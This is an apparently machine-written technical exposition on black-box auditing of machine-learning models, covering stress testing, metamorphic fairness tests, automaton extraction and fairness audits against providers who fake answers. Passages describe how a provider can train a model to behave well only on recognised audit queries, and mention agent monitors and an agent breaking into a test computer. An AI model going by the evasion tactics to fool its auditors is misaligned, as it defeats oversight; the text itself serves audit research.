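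The reward prioritizes finding a collision, then finding a likely one. A run that ends without a collision gets a penalty of 100,000 plus 10,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian, so the algorithm can tell which of two such runs came closer to a collision. Each step before the end adds a small penalty that grows as the disturbance becomes more unusual, and a collision adds no penalty.

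In the standard version, the reward for each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the run with the highest total is the most likely one. Suppose one collision needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another needs two with a probability of 0.5 each and one with a probability of 0.001. The totals are −6.9 and −8.3, so the first collision, which is four times as likely, scores higher. The penalty for a run without a collision has to be much larger in magnitude than these totals, because otherwise an ordinary walk across the road would score highest.

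Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had the software only as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so they couldn't save a situation and return to it. Their algorithm instead chose the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. Because the same sequence of seeds always produces the same flight, it could return to any situation by replaying the seeds from the start.

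It explored these sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of the choices tried so far. At each branch, it picks the seed with the largest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to the branch, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the seed, and c is a constant. The second term is large for seeds with few trials, so the algorithm doesn't commit too early to the first promising path. Beyond the edge of the tree, it picks seeds at random.

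The team searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, running 2,000 simulated flights for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the first pilot took to respond to an instruction. That pilot then started to climb from below the other aircraft, and the two came too close 36 seconds into the encounter. The developers could examine such a case directly. Other cases occurred only when pilots steered against their instructions before obeying them, which the team considered very unlikely.

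The algorithm was choosing the pilots' movements, so the 18% isn't a collision rate. A later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 0.017% of nearly six million randomly simulated encounters.

Lee and colleagues also ran two systems side by side and rewarded the algorithm when one failed and the other didn't. A lender could search the same way for applicants whom the old version of its classifier approved but the new version wrongly rejects. In driving simulations, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which disturbances to choose. This found failures that were more likely to occur, and it used less computation.

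Koren and colleagues say that the most likely failure gives a bound, because no other failure is more likely. This bound applies to each scenario separately and doesn't limit their total probability. A million scenarios with a probability of one in a billion each add up to one in a thousand. The bound also requires the algorithm to find the true maximum, and they acknowledge that it can settle on a local one. It also requires accurate models of everyone in the scene. If simulated pedestrians never run, the search can't show how the car handles one who does.

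### Metamorphic testing

The cost functions so far needed a specification of which answers are wrong. Metamorphic testing needs only a relation between answers, such as the earlier requirement that changing only an applicant's surname doesn't change the decision.

Let f(x) be the model's decision on application x, and let x′ be the same application with a different name. The relation is f(x) = f(x′). To test it, the auditor submits 2,000 real or invented applications, each under two names, and counts the pairs with different decisions.

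Suppose 60 pairs, or 3%, get different decisions. The model rejects only the applicant with the second name in 45 of these pairs, and only the applicant with the first name in the other 15. If the model favoured neither name overall, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 7,400 such audits. If the auditor drew the 2,000 applications at random from the lender's applicants, the exact interval from the previous section for the share of applicants whose decision depends on the name is 2.3% to 3.8%. Most violations will come from applicants near the cutoff, so a set of very strong applications could have produced none.

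If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, each violation proves that the name changed that decision. A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so the auditor needs a control. If the model approves a borderline applicant 90% of the time, two identical submissions will disagree in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The auditor should therefore also submit applications twice under the same name, and count only disagreement above that rate as an effect of the name.

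A violation does not show what caused it. The model may respond to the ethnic group that a name suggests or to something irrelevant, such as the name's length, so the auditor needs several names for each group. The relation can also be wrong. An auditor might assume that asking for a smaller loan never turns an approval into a rejection, but a lender with a minimum loan size will violate that relation for a good reason. And even if changing the name never changes the decision, the model may still discriminate through the postcode.

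Fairness is a popular subject for these tests because the relations are easy to write. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) used these relations to look for bias in LLaMA and GPT models against people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (2025) studies which relations to try first, since there are many possible relations and a limited number of queries. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) also cites metamorphic tests for image generators and for invented facts in systems that answer from retrieved documents.

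### Reconstructing a model with L*

An auditor can also use the audited model's answers to build a simpler model, called a surrogate, and study it to choose better queries for the audited model. The best-understood surrogate is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Each symbol moves it from one state to another, and its current state determines its output.

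In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that reconstructs an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query returns the automaton's output on one sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton gives the correct output on every sequence, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't.

Suppose a neural network has learned from a bank's records to decide whether an account is open or locked after a series of PIN entries. Write C for a correct PIN and W for a wrong one. Unknown to the auditor, the network locks an account for good after two wrong PINs in a row. L* works as follows:

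1. It asks about the empty sequence, C and W. The network answers "open" each time, so L* proposes an automaton with one state, in which the account is always open.
2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample WW, for which the network answers "locked".
3. L* records the answers for W and WW. The network gives "open" both for the empty sequence and for W, but one more wrong PIN leads to "open" in the first case and "locked" in the second. They must therefore be different states, so L* adds a column to its table for the status after one more wrong PIN.
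4. It fills in the table and checks what happens when it adds one more PIN to each sequence.

| PINs so far | Status | Status after one more wrong PIN |
|---|---|---|
| none | open | open |
| W | open | locked |
| WW | locked | locked |

Each row is a state. The sequences C and WC have the same entries as the first row, while WWC and WWW have the same entries as the third, so no further state is needed. L* constructs a three-state automaton, and the second equivalence query confirms it. The whole process takes 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

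If the audited model behaves like a finite automaton and every answer to L*'s queries is correct, L* always finds the smallest automaton that matches the model. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

### Equivalence from the outside

A black-box auditor can answer membership queries by running the model, but nobody can answer the equivalence queries. If the network had a flaw that reopened a locked account after 20 correct PINs in a row, its outputs for all 11 membership queries would be the same, and L* would still propose the same three states.

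An auditor who knew an upper limit on the network's number of states could determine whether it matches the three-state proposal by testing every sequence up to a certain length. The flawed network behaves like an automaton with 22 states, so any difference from the proposal must appear on some sequence of at most 23 PINs. There are about 17 million such sequences, and testing them all would take two days at 100 queries a second. With a limit of 100 states, the auditor would have to try sequences of up to 101 PINs, and there are about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> of those. Auditors rarely know any such limit for a trained network.

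The usual substitute is to draw sequences at random and compare the two answers. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a rule that goes back to Angluin. In the r-th round of testing, the auditor draws

(1/ε)(ln(1/γ) + r ln 2)

sequences and accepts the proposed automaton if the answers agree on all of them. For ε = 1% and γ = 5%, this means 369 sequences in the first round and 439 in the second. The rule of three would need only 299, but each round gives a bad automaton another chance to pass. The formula limits that chance to γ/2 in the first round, γ/4 in the second and so on, which adds up to at most γ.

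The accepted automaton is then "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" means that it disagrees with the network on fewer than 1% of sequences, and "probably" means that the procedure has at most a 5% chance of accepting one that disagrees more often. The 1% refers to the distribution that the auditor sampled from. If each PIN in the sample is equally likely to be correct or wrong, the chance that a run of 20 correct ones starts at any given point is about one in a million. The three-state automaton will pass and the guarantee will hold, but a customer who gets locked out and keeps entering the correct PIN will soon encounter the flaw.

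### Black-box checking

The auditor's real aim is to find violations, and for that an accurate copy of the whole model may be unnecessary. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed black-box checking in 1999 to use the specification from the start. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, describe the loop:

1. A learning algorithm such as L* builds a first, usually very small, automaton.
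2. A model checker, a program that can examine every possible run of an automaton, looks for a sequence on which the automaton breaks the specification.
3. If it finds one, the auditor sends that sequence to the real system. If the system gives the same forbidden output, the auditor has found a failure. Otherwise the automaton was wrong, and the learning algorithm corrects it.
4. If the automaton meets the specification, the auditor tests whether it matches the real system. Any difference leads to another correction. If no difference turns up, the procedure stops and reports that it found no violation.

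In the PIN example, the specification could be that two wrong PINs in a row lock the account. The first automaton, which is always open, violates this rule on WW. The auditor tries WW on the network, which outputs "locked", so the automaton is wrong. This gives L* a counterexample without random sampling.

Pellen and colleagues tested the method on 77 models of real network protocols and machine controllers. In systems simple enough to learn completely, it found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed to learn the full automaton first. It also found 94% of the violations in a set of harder industrial controllers that it couldn't always learn in full. One controller had 3,966 states, but automata averaging 29 states were enough to expose violations of 5 of its 17 requirements. But all the systems tested were conventional and deterministic, and the auditor needs a written specification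 for the model checker.

*Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) covers systems that answer partly at random. It replaces the automaton with one whose transitions have probabilities, estimates those probabilities by repeating input sequences, and uses statistical tests to decide whether the automaton and the real system differ.

If black-box checking finds no failures, its guarantee comes entirely from the last random comparison between the automaton and the real system. The final automaton meets the specification, so any sampled sequence on which the system violated the specification would have shown up as a difference. The auditor could have obtained the same bound by checking the same sequences directly against the specification. The automaton helps the auditor find failures faster, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee when none are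 found.

### From recurrent networks to agents

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) was among the first papers to use L* on a trained neural network. Recurrent networks, which were then common for language, read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal list of numbers. Some of the networks had perfect accuracy on their training and test data, yet the method quickly found short sequences that they got wrong. The method needed white-box access because it answered equivalence queries by grouping the network's internal states.

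Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three methods that use only a network's outputs. They generated 30 random automata with at most 30 states, trained a recurrent network to imitate each, and wrote 138 specifications that a perfect imitation would meet. The first method tested random sequences. The second extracted an automaton from the network and then checked it. The third, a version of black-box checking, interleaved extraction and checking. Each run had a limit of ten minutes.

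| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average time | Average queries | Average length of failing sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 seconds | 286,063 | 111 |
| Extraction, then checking | 30 | 444 seconds | 3,701,916 | 7 |
| Interleaved | 109 | 21 seconds | 28,318 | 11 |

The interleaved method used a tenth as many queries as random sampling, but random sampling found more violations. The networks only had to reach 95% accuracy on their training data, so many of their mistakes were probably common enough for random sequences to trigger. In a second experiment, on seven networks that had learned which chains of contact between people were possible, both methods took under half a second on average. Extracting first was by far the worst method in both experiments, because it spent time on details of the network that were irrelevant to the specification.

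The automaton's clearest advantage was in explaining the failures. A short failing sequence often points to the mistake, which is hard to see in a sequence of 111 symbols. If a failing sequence passed through a loop in the automaton, the team repeated the loop up to 100 times and tested the longer sequences. This produced a family of failures for 81 of the 109 violations.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have since replaced recurrent networks in most work on language. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained one-layer transformers on simple rules about strings of 0s and 1s. For five of seven rules, they recovered the exact automaton in all three attempts. For the rule "the number of 1s is odd", the transformers were accurate only on strings shorter than those in training. An automaton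 for this rule needs two states, but the extraction can produce a large one when a network has learned no simple rule. Like Weiss and colleagues, they used the network's internal numbers to look for differences. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) does the same. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) applied active learning to GPT-2, a small language model, with restrictions on the text it could generate. It learned automata with probabilities for the next symbol, which normally requires grey-box access.

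Language-model agents, which use tools over many steps, are harder to query. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) learns an automaton from two to ten recorded runs, because nobody can run an agent thousands of times on a live website to learn one. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) also uses recordings. It reduces each step to an action, such as "search" or "edit", and treats all moments after the same action as one state. On 12 public datasets, this gave automata with 7 to 43 states, which helped predict whether a run would fail.

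Recordings don't show what an agent wouldn't do, and Cho and colleagues cite a classic proof that examples of what it did can't identify the true automaton on their own. Their automata also describe the tools and tasks more than the model. On one customer-service benchmark, a single automaton fitted the runs of four language models perfectly, so an auditor would have to compare how often each model takes each path to find out how they differ.

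*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) estimates such frequencies from 20 recorded runs of an agent breaking into a test computer, using a language model to sort the agent's commands into categories. In one scenario, the agent had already seen a way to take full control but used it immediately only 30% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits similar chains of probabilities and tests how well they describe the recorded runs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that uses such a chain to warn of unsafe states.

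These agent methods learn an automaton from recorded runs and, unlike black-box checking, don't choose new queries to correct it. They can help an auditor decide where to look, but the automaton won't include a dangerous action that is missing from the recordings.

### When a search finds nothing

The search by Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of the 100 aircraft encounters. They state that either no near collision was reachable from the starting positions or the algorithm failed to find one.

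As in Kaur's comparison of safe and unsafe models, the value of a search that finds nothing depends on how often the same search would find a fault in a faulty model. If it would find one in 80% of faulty models and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 17%. If it would find one in only 10% of them, the probability falls from 50% to 47%. A success rate measured on models with known faults applies only to similar faults.

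A search that finds no failures doesn't by itself limit the failure rate. Suppose a search makes 10,000 queries and, because it started with a wealthy applicant, never tries an income below $40,000. A model that wrongly rejects everyone below that income would give the same answers to those queries as a model that doesn't. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.03%, but that limit would be meaningless because the auditor didn't draw the queries at random from any population of applicants. According to the survey on safety validation, confidence in a system grows with additional sampling if no failures turn up, but additional queries don't help if they stay in the same range of incomes.

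With an assumption about the model, a search can also bound the scores of untested applicants. If a 1% change in income never moves the score by more than five points, then an eligible applicant who scores 640 rules out failures among all applicants whose income is within 8% of theirs and whose other details are the same. Queries alone can't confirm this limit, just as they can't confirm the earlier assumption that a higher income never hurts an applicant.

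Without assumptions of this kind, the auditor needs a separate random sample. With a budget of 10,000 queries, for example, the auditor could use 3,000 on randomly drawn applicants and 7,000 on the search. If the system fails on none of the random applicants, that would put an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. The search can also start from the random applicants, as long as its own queries are left out when calculating the bound.

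## When the provider may answer auditors differently

A bound from a random sample holds for the provider's customers only if their answers come from the same model as the auditor's. A lender that faces a fine for failing an audit could answer the auditor truthfully and install a different model afterwards, or it could run one model for the auditor and another for its customers.

Most research on this problem uses the example of the fairness gap, the difference in acceptance rates between two groups, which papers also call demographic parity or statistical parity. If a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. An auditor can measure it without knowing who deserved a loan, since it depends only on the decisions. That also makes it easy to fake, because a provider can close the gap by approving more women, whether or not they can repay. If the provider is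 honest, about 770 random applicants from each group are enough to estimate the gap to within five points with 95% confidence.

### Models that fit the answers so far

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask what an audit can guarantee about a model that the provider installs later. They assume that the auditor knows the hypothesis class H, and knows the population well enough to calculate the gap of any model in it. The auditor queries a set S of people and records the answers of the current model h*. The version space consists of all models in the class that give the same answers:

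H(h*, S) = {h in H : h(x) = h*(x) for every x in S}.

The provider can switch to any model in the version space without getting caught, because an auditor who repeats the old queries will get the old answers. Switching to any other model would change at least one answer. An estimate is manipulation-proof to within ε if it is within ε of the gap of every model in the version space. The best estimate is the midpoint between the largest and smallest of these gaps, so they must differ by at most 2ε for any estimate to meet this standard.

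Suppose the lender approves everyone whose credit score reaches a threshold, and there are 1,024 possible thresholds. A halving search, like the earlier one for an income threshold, leaves only one after ten queries, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. The auditor can then calculate the gap from the distribution of scores in each group, and the provider can't move the threshold without contradicting an earlier answer. The auditor may be able to stop early. If 16 thresholds remain after six queries and their gaps range from 11 to 13 points, an estimate of 12 is manipulation-proof to within one point.

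Now suppose the model can be anything. The population has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the auditor queries 100 of each. The model approves 50 of the men and 50 of the women, so the measured gap is zero. If the auditor chose these people at random, the current model's true gap is probably within about 13 points of zero. But the provider could later switch to a model that gives the same answers for those 200 people, approves all the other men and rejects all the other women. It would approve 95% of men and 5% of women, a gap of 90 points. The opposite switch would produce a gap of 90 points in favour of women, so the best manipulation-proof estimate is zero, plus or minus 90 points. To reduce the margin to five points, the auditor would have to query 950 people in each group.

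### Choosing whom to ask

Between these extremes, the choice of queries matters. Yan and Zhang describe the audit as a game in which the auditor picks a person and an opponent picks whichever answer will prolong the audit most, as long as some model in the class fits all the answers. Let V be the current version space and V[x, y] the part of it that gives answer y for person x. The number of queries still needed is

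Cost(V) = 1 + min<sub>x</sub> max<sub>y</sub> Cost(V[x, y]),

and it is zero once the spread of gaps in V is at most 2ε. An auditor who always picks the person that achieves the minimum needs at most Cost(H) queries, and no strategy without random choices can guarantee success with fewer.

However, calculating this cost is infeasible for large classes. Yan and Zhang prove that even a rough approximation is out of reach under a standard assumption in complexity theory. They therefore propose a practical algorithm that works by guessing:

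1. It picks a model that fits the answers so far.
2. It looks for a small set of people such that every model agreeing with the guess on all of them has nearly the same gap. To build this set, it repeatedly finds the two agreeing models with the largest and smallest gaps, then adds people on whom at least one of the two differs from the guess.
3. It queries the provider about these people. If all the answers match the guess, the audit is over. Otherwise the algorithm uses the mistake to make a better guess.

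If each wrong guess eliminates at least half the remaining models, the auditor makes at most ten wrong guesses for a class of 1,024 models. The total number of queries exceeds the optimum by factors that grow only with the logarithms of the class size and the population size.

Knowing the model class can also help when the provider is honest. For a linear classifier, which approves applicants when a weighted sum of their features is high enough, Yan and Zhang find the point along each feature's axis where the decision flips. If the features are normally distributed within each group, these points determine the gap between groups. With 20 features, estimating the gap to within one percentage point takes around a thousand queries, compared with nearly 40,000 for random sampling.

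### When the model can fit any data

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that clever questions are useless if the hypothesis class contains every possible model. Let a and b be the fractions of the two groups that the auditor has queried. The spread of gaps in the version space is then

2 − (a + b).

In the example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, both fractions are 0.1, so the spread is 1.8, or 180 points. The formula doesn't depend on which people the auditor chose or on what the model answered. If every model is possible, an answer about one person carries no information about anyone else, so a random sample with the same number of people from each group does as well as any other strategy. The same is true if the auditor doesn't know the hypothesis class, because the auditor must then treat every model as possible.

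Real model classes are more limited, so Godinot and colleagues also studied a toy model that memorises approvals for up to m people and rejects everyone else. In a simulated population of 1,000, with m = 500, even the best choice of 300 people to query left a spread of about 100 points. With 100 queries and m above 700, the best choice was no better than a random one.

The argument extends to models that can fit any answers on the audited people while following some other rule almost perfectly elsewhere. Large modern models often behave roughly like this. A provider with such a model doesn't need to lie, because it can train the model to give the expected answers on the audited cases and follow a different rule on the rest. This extension is weaker than the main theorem because it sets a minimum spread that no auditor can avoid, but doesn't show that random sampling reaches that minimum.

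Godinot and colleagues experimented with records of 395 school students, 6,172 US defendants (the COMPAS dataset) and 22,268 adults with known incomes. They tried linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees, which combine many small trees, under about 500 settings. They treated each combination of model type and settings as a separate hypothesis class and measured its capacity by how well it could fit random labels. They audited a random tenth of each dataset and calculated the spread of gaps.

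The spread grew with capacity. On the student and income data, it reached almost the full 200 points for the highest-capacity classes. The effect was smaller on COMPAS, where no class could fit random labels well. Linear models left very little spread on the two larger datasets, but even they could be hard to audit on the small student dataset.

The settings that predicted best on new data usually had low capacity, and on the two larger datasets they left a spread close to zero. An honest provider that only wants good predictions might therefore be easy to audit. But a dishonest one could choose the settings that were hardest to audit and usually lose less than 1% in accuracy. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on the student data. Nothing in this framework prevents such a choice, because the provider chooses its class before declaring it to the auditor.

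### Explanations of single decisions

If answers alone reveal too little, the auditor could ask the provider for reasons. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare this to asking for reasons from a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. They prove that a single explanation from a remote service can't be trusted.

Suppose a lender's decision tree requires an income of $60,000 from applicants over 60 and $30,000 from everyone else. It rejects a 65-year-old who earns $40,000. Before explaining the decision, the lender removes the age question and the branch for younger applicants from a copy of the tree. The remaining tree rejects anyone earning less than $60,000, and the lender explains that tree truthfully. The applicant can confirm that they earn less than $60,000 and that the lender rejected them, but they can't see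 that a 45-year-old with the same income was approved under a different tree.

Such a cover story always exists. Every classifier that uses only permitted information has a counterpart that reverses all its decisions, and exactly one of the two gives the decision that the applicant received. Half of all permitted classifiers are therefore consistent with that decision, and the provider can base its explanation on whichever of them sounds most convincing.

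The auditor can expose the lie by comparing several answers, using the same metamorphic test as with surnames. This means looking for two applicants who differ only in forbidden information, such as age, and get different decisions. Every discriminating model has at least one such pair, but in the worst case the auditor would have to search all possible inputs to find it.

Le Merrer and Trédan measured how common these pairs were in a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict credit risk and treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign status as forbidden. They then gave each of 50 customers the forbidden details of the other 49 in turn. On average, this changed 4.25% of the predictions. Swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%.

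At those rates, an auditor would need just over 100 independent pairs for a 99% chance of exposing the lie in the first case, and about 1,700 in the second. (The paper's own figures are 160 and 2,555.) An auditor with access to an interface could test that many pairs, but a customer with one rejection letter could not. Filling in random values instead of real customers' details changed about 8% of predictions, but the resulting profiles looked artificial. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that a provider might detect such profiles, or block users who send too many queries.

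Honest explanations are much more useful. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers counterfactual explanations, which give the most similar input that would have received the opposite decision. For a linear model, the differences between the two inputs are proportional to the model's weights. If the lender's explanation changes the applicant's income and debt but not the postcode, the weight on the postcode is zero, so one query establishes that postcode affects no applicant's decision.

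An auditor can partly check such an explanation by querying inputs closer to the original. If one of them gets the opposite decision, the explanation was false. But checking explanations can take more queries than ignoring them. For another type of explanation, which describes a region where nearly all inputs get the same decision, Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who suspects lies should test pairs of inputs directly. They also note that if all the answers and explanations come from a different model, the auditor cannot tell.

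### Comparing answers with private data

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a provider that recognises audit queries and changes its answers to them. The auditor checks whether the answers are fair and whether a reasonable model for the task would plausibly give them. An auditor who already knows some of the right answers has a better chance of detecting the manipulation.

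Suppose the auditor queries 500 men and 500 women, and the real model approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Each reversed decision can reduce the gap by 0.2 points, so the provider has to reverse 100 of its 1,000 answers to close it. The auditor has a private list of correct answers, and the real model gets 15% of them wrong. If the provider reverses decisions without regard to correctness, about 85 of the changes introduce errors and 15 remove them, so the error rate rises to about 22%. The auditor will notice if their limit is 20% errors, but not if it is 25%.

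The list has to stay private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider that knows exactly which sets of answers the auditor would find plausible can always choose one that is also fair. (If none of the plausible sets were fair, the auditor would know without an audit that the provider was unfair.) A public dataset therefore gives no protection against a provider that knows the auditor will use it.

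They also derive a formula for the chance of detection, assuming all plausible models are equally likely. If the correct answers show no gap, the chance is zero, because closing the gap moves the provider's answers closer to the correct ones. If the correct answers show a gap, and the ratio of that gap to the auditor's tolerance stays fixed, the chance approaches 1 as the number of queries grows.

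The experiments in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, on photographs of celebrities and US census records on employment, were less encouraging. The simulated provider faked its answers by applying existing methods for making models fairer only to the audit queries. It could hide fairness gaps of 10 to 20 points. The auditor's tolerance was the error rate of the most accurate model the researchers could train. Increasing the number of queries to 5,000 left the provider unable to hide any gap in one of four cases. The task in that case was recognising whether a person was smiling, which is easy enough that the auditor could set a strict tolerance. In the other three cases, some unfairness stayed hidden.

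Such a strict tolerance would also flag an honest provider whose model was merely less accurate. For loans, the auditor would also need a source of correct answers for rejected applicants, such as a written lending policy.

### Audits that allow updates

The manipulation-proof standard can also be too strict. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that the answers to Yan and Zhang's queries reveal enough to reconstruct almost the whole model. A provider that must keep all those answers the same can hardly change its model. But audits can take months, and a lender may have good reasons to update its model during that time if markets shift.

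In an alternative scheme, the provider tells the auditor which class of models it wants to move to. The auditor estimates the current model's gap from a random sample of its decisions, then looks for models in the new class with the same gap. A weak audit finds one such model, and a strong audit finds all of them. The provider may then change individual decisions, including those on audited people, as long as the gap stays the same.

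The sample size for a weak audit grows roughly in proportion to what Ajarra and Basu call the SP (statistical parity) dimension, divided by ε². This dimension reflects only those differences between models that change the gap. For example, there are eight ways to approve or reject two men and one woman, but only five possible gaps: −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100 points. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, which governs the sample size for learning a model. For classes with infinite VC dimension, neither kind of audit is possible. The auditor can still measure the current gap with an ordinary random sample, but can't use that measurement to certify replacements from such a class.

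Ajarra and Basu tested the method on updates from a simple linear model to a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 samples, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on the student data. They represented each new class by a fixed number of sampled models, since checking every model in it would be impossible.

This approach requires the provider to answer truthfully about its current model and to choose its next model from the approved ones. It helps an honest lender avoid a needless freeze, but does little against a lender that runs a separate model for auditors.

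### When only some answers are false

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) allows the provider to falsify some of its answers. It also extends the fairness gap to more than two groups by taking the largest gap between any two.

Each query contains one person from every group, and the provider reports only how its decisions about them compare. If the provider reports no difference between a man and a woman, the auditor doesn't learn whether it approved both or rejected both. The average difference still equals the gap in approval rates, no matter how the auditor matches people, and the provider reveals less about its model.

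To cope with false answers, the auditor replaces each query with many similar ones and takes the most common answer. Let β be the chance that one of these answers is misleading, either because the provider falsified it or because the similar people really do get different decisions. If an honest audit would need N queries, and δ is the permitted chance of error, the number of repetitions per query is

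(2/(1 − 2β)²) ln(2N/δ).

With N = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the formula gives 34 repetitions if β is 10% and 530 if β is 40%. It does not work at 50%, because false answers are then as common as true ones.

In a test on COMPAS with a linear model, the provider could falsify each comparison with 40% probability. The error in the estimated gap rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 points. An auditor who instead tried to reconstruct the model had no error when the provider answered honestly, but an error of 7.4 points under attack.

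The guarantee requires the chance of falsification to stay below one half for every query, regardless of earlier queries and answers. A provider that recognises the auditor has no reason to keep that chance low. The assumption is more plausible if the provider can identify only some of the audit queries.

### Making audit queries hard to recognise

To run separate models for auditors and customers, a provider has to tell the two groups apart. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that the provider receives all the audit queries at once and recognises every one, which is the worst case for the auditor. They note that auditors usually send queries one at a time, through a website or a programming interface. If the queries also come from many ordinary accounts and describe realistic people, the provider has to guess which answers to falsify.

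Suppose the true gap is 20 points, and the provider recognises 30% of the audit queries in each group and answers those without any gap. The auditor will measure a gap of about 14 points. The provider could treat more queries as suspicious, but it would then give fair answers to some real customers too. If it can't distinguish auditors from customers at all, it can only hide the gap from the auditor by removing it for everyone.

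Auditors who want their queries to look like ordinary use are limited in what they can send. A halving search sends a series of nearly identical applicants, and a test for discrimination sends the same applicant twice with one detail changed, so a provider can easily spot either. Random samples of realistic applicants are less conspicuous, and the theorem by Godinot and colleagues suggests that auditors of high-capacity models lose little by relying on them.

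Even when audit queries are inconspicuous, the provider can change its model after the audit. The auditor can repeat the audit later with a fresh random sample to measure the gap of the model then in use. This may be more realistic than expecting the first audit to cover every model the provider could switch to.

### Committing to one model

A provider can also use cryptography to prove that its answers come from one fixed model. Before the audit, it publishes a commitment to the model, a short string of digits computed from the weights and some random numbers. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but the provider can't feasibly find different weights that match it. With each answer, the provider then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the answer came from the committed model. The auditor can check the proof without trusting the provider, and the proof reveals nothing else about the model.

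In the example with 100 men and 100 women, the provider could no longer switch to a model with a gap of 90 points unless it published a new commitment, which would call for a new audit. The margin of about 13 points from random sampling would then apply to the model that customers use. This works only if customers' answers also come with proofs, since otherwise the provider could use the committed model only for the auditor. The provider also has to publish the commitment before the auditor chooses the queries. Otherwise it could train a model to do well on those queries and commit to that one.

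Godinot and colleagues recommend that regulators explore certificates of this general kind or demand more than black-box access. Yadav and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to keep the model confidential. They also suggest a simpler arrangement in which the provider gives its model to a trusted third party who answers the auditor's queries. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say existing cryptographic methods are more intrusive and technically restrictive, and have yet to be adopted. As with proofs of training, the extra computation is a serious obstacle for large models. Without proofs, an auditor can still look for statistical signs that the provider has swapped the model, or for signs of manipulation in the model's internals if the provider grants access to them.

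## Checking which model is being served

An audit result applies only to the model the auditor tested, so customers need to know whether the interface they use runs that model. For a loan classifier, they can compare its decisions with those of a reference copy, which is a trusted copy of the model the provider claims to serve. A single disagreement shows that the two differ. Two identical copies of a language model can disagree by chance, so customers have to compare how often the served model and the reference copy give each kind of answer.

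Providers' documentation rarely establishes which model is being served. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer language models through their own interfaces. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model behind the interface was the one in the safety report. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten releases. By contrast, the hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a string computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later check that the version is still the same.

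*Ventor-QTest* (2026) includes the version, numerical precision and text-generation settings in the provider's claim, along with the model's weights. Precision matters because providers can save money through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The quantized model's answers differ slightly from the original's.

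### A two-sample test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the check as a standard statistical problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to the interface and the reference copy, under the same settings, and tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The test has four parts:

- The null hypothesis is that, for these prompts, the interface gives every possible answer with the same probability as the reference copy.
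- The test statistic is a number that measures how far apart the two sets of answers are.
- The false-alarm rate is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. The auditor chooses a limit, such as 5%, and sets the threshold for the statistic accordingly.
- The power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the models do differ. It depends on the substitute and on the number of queries.

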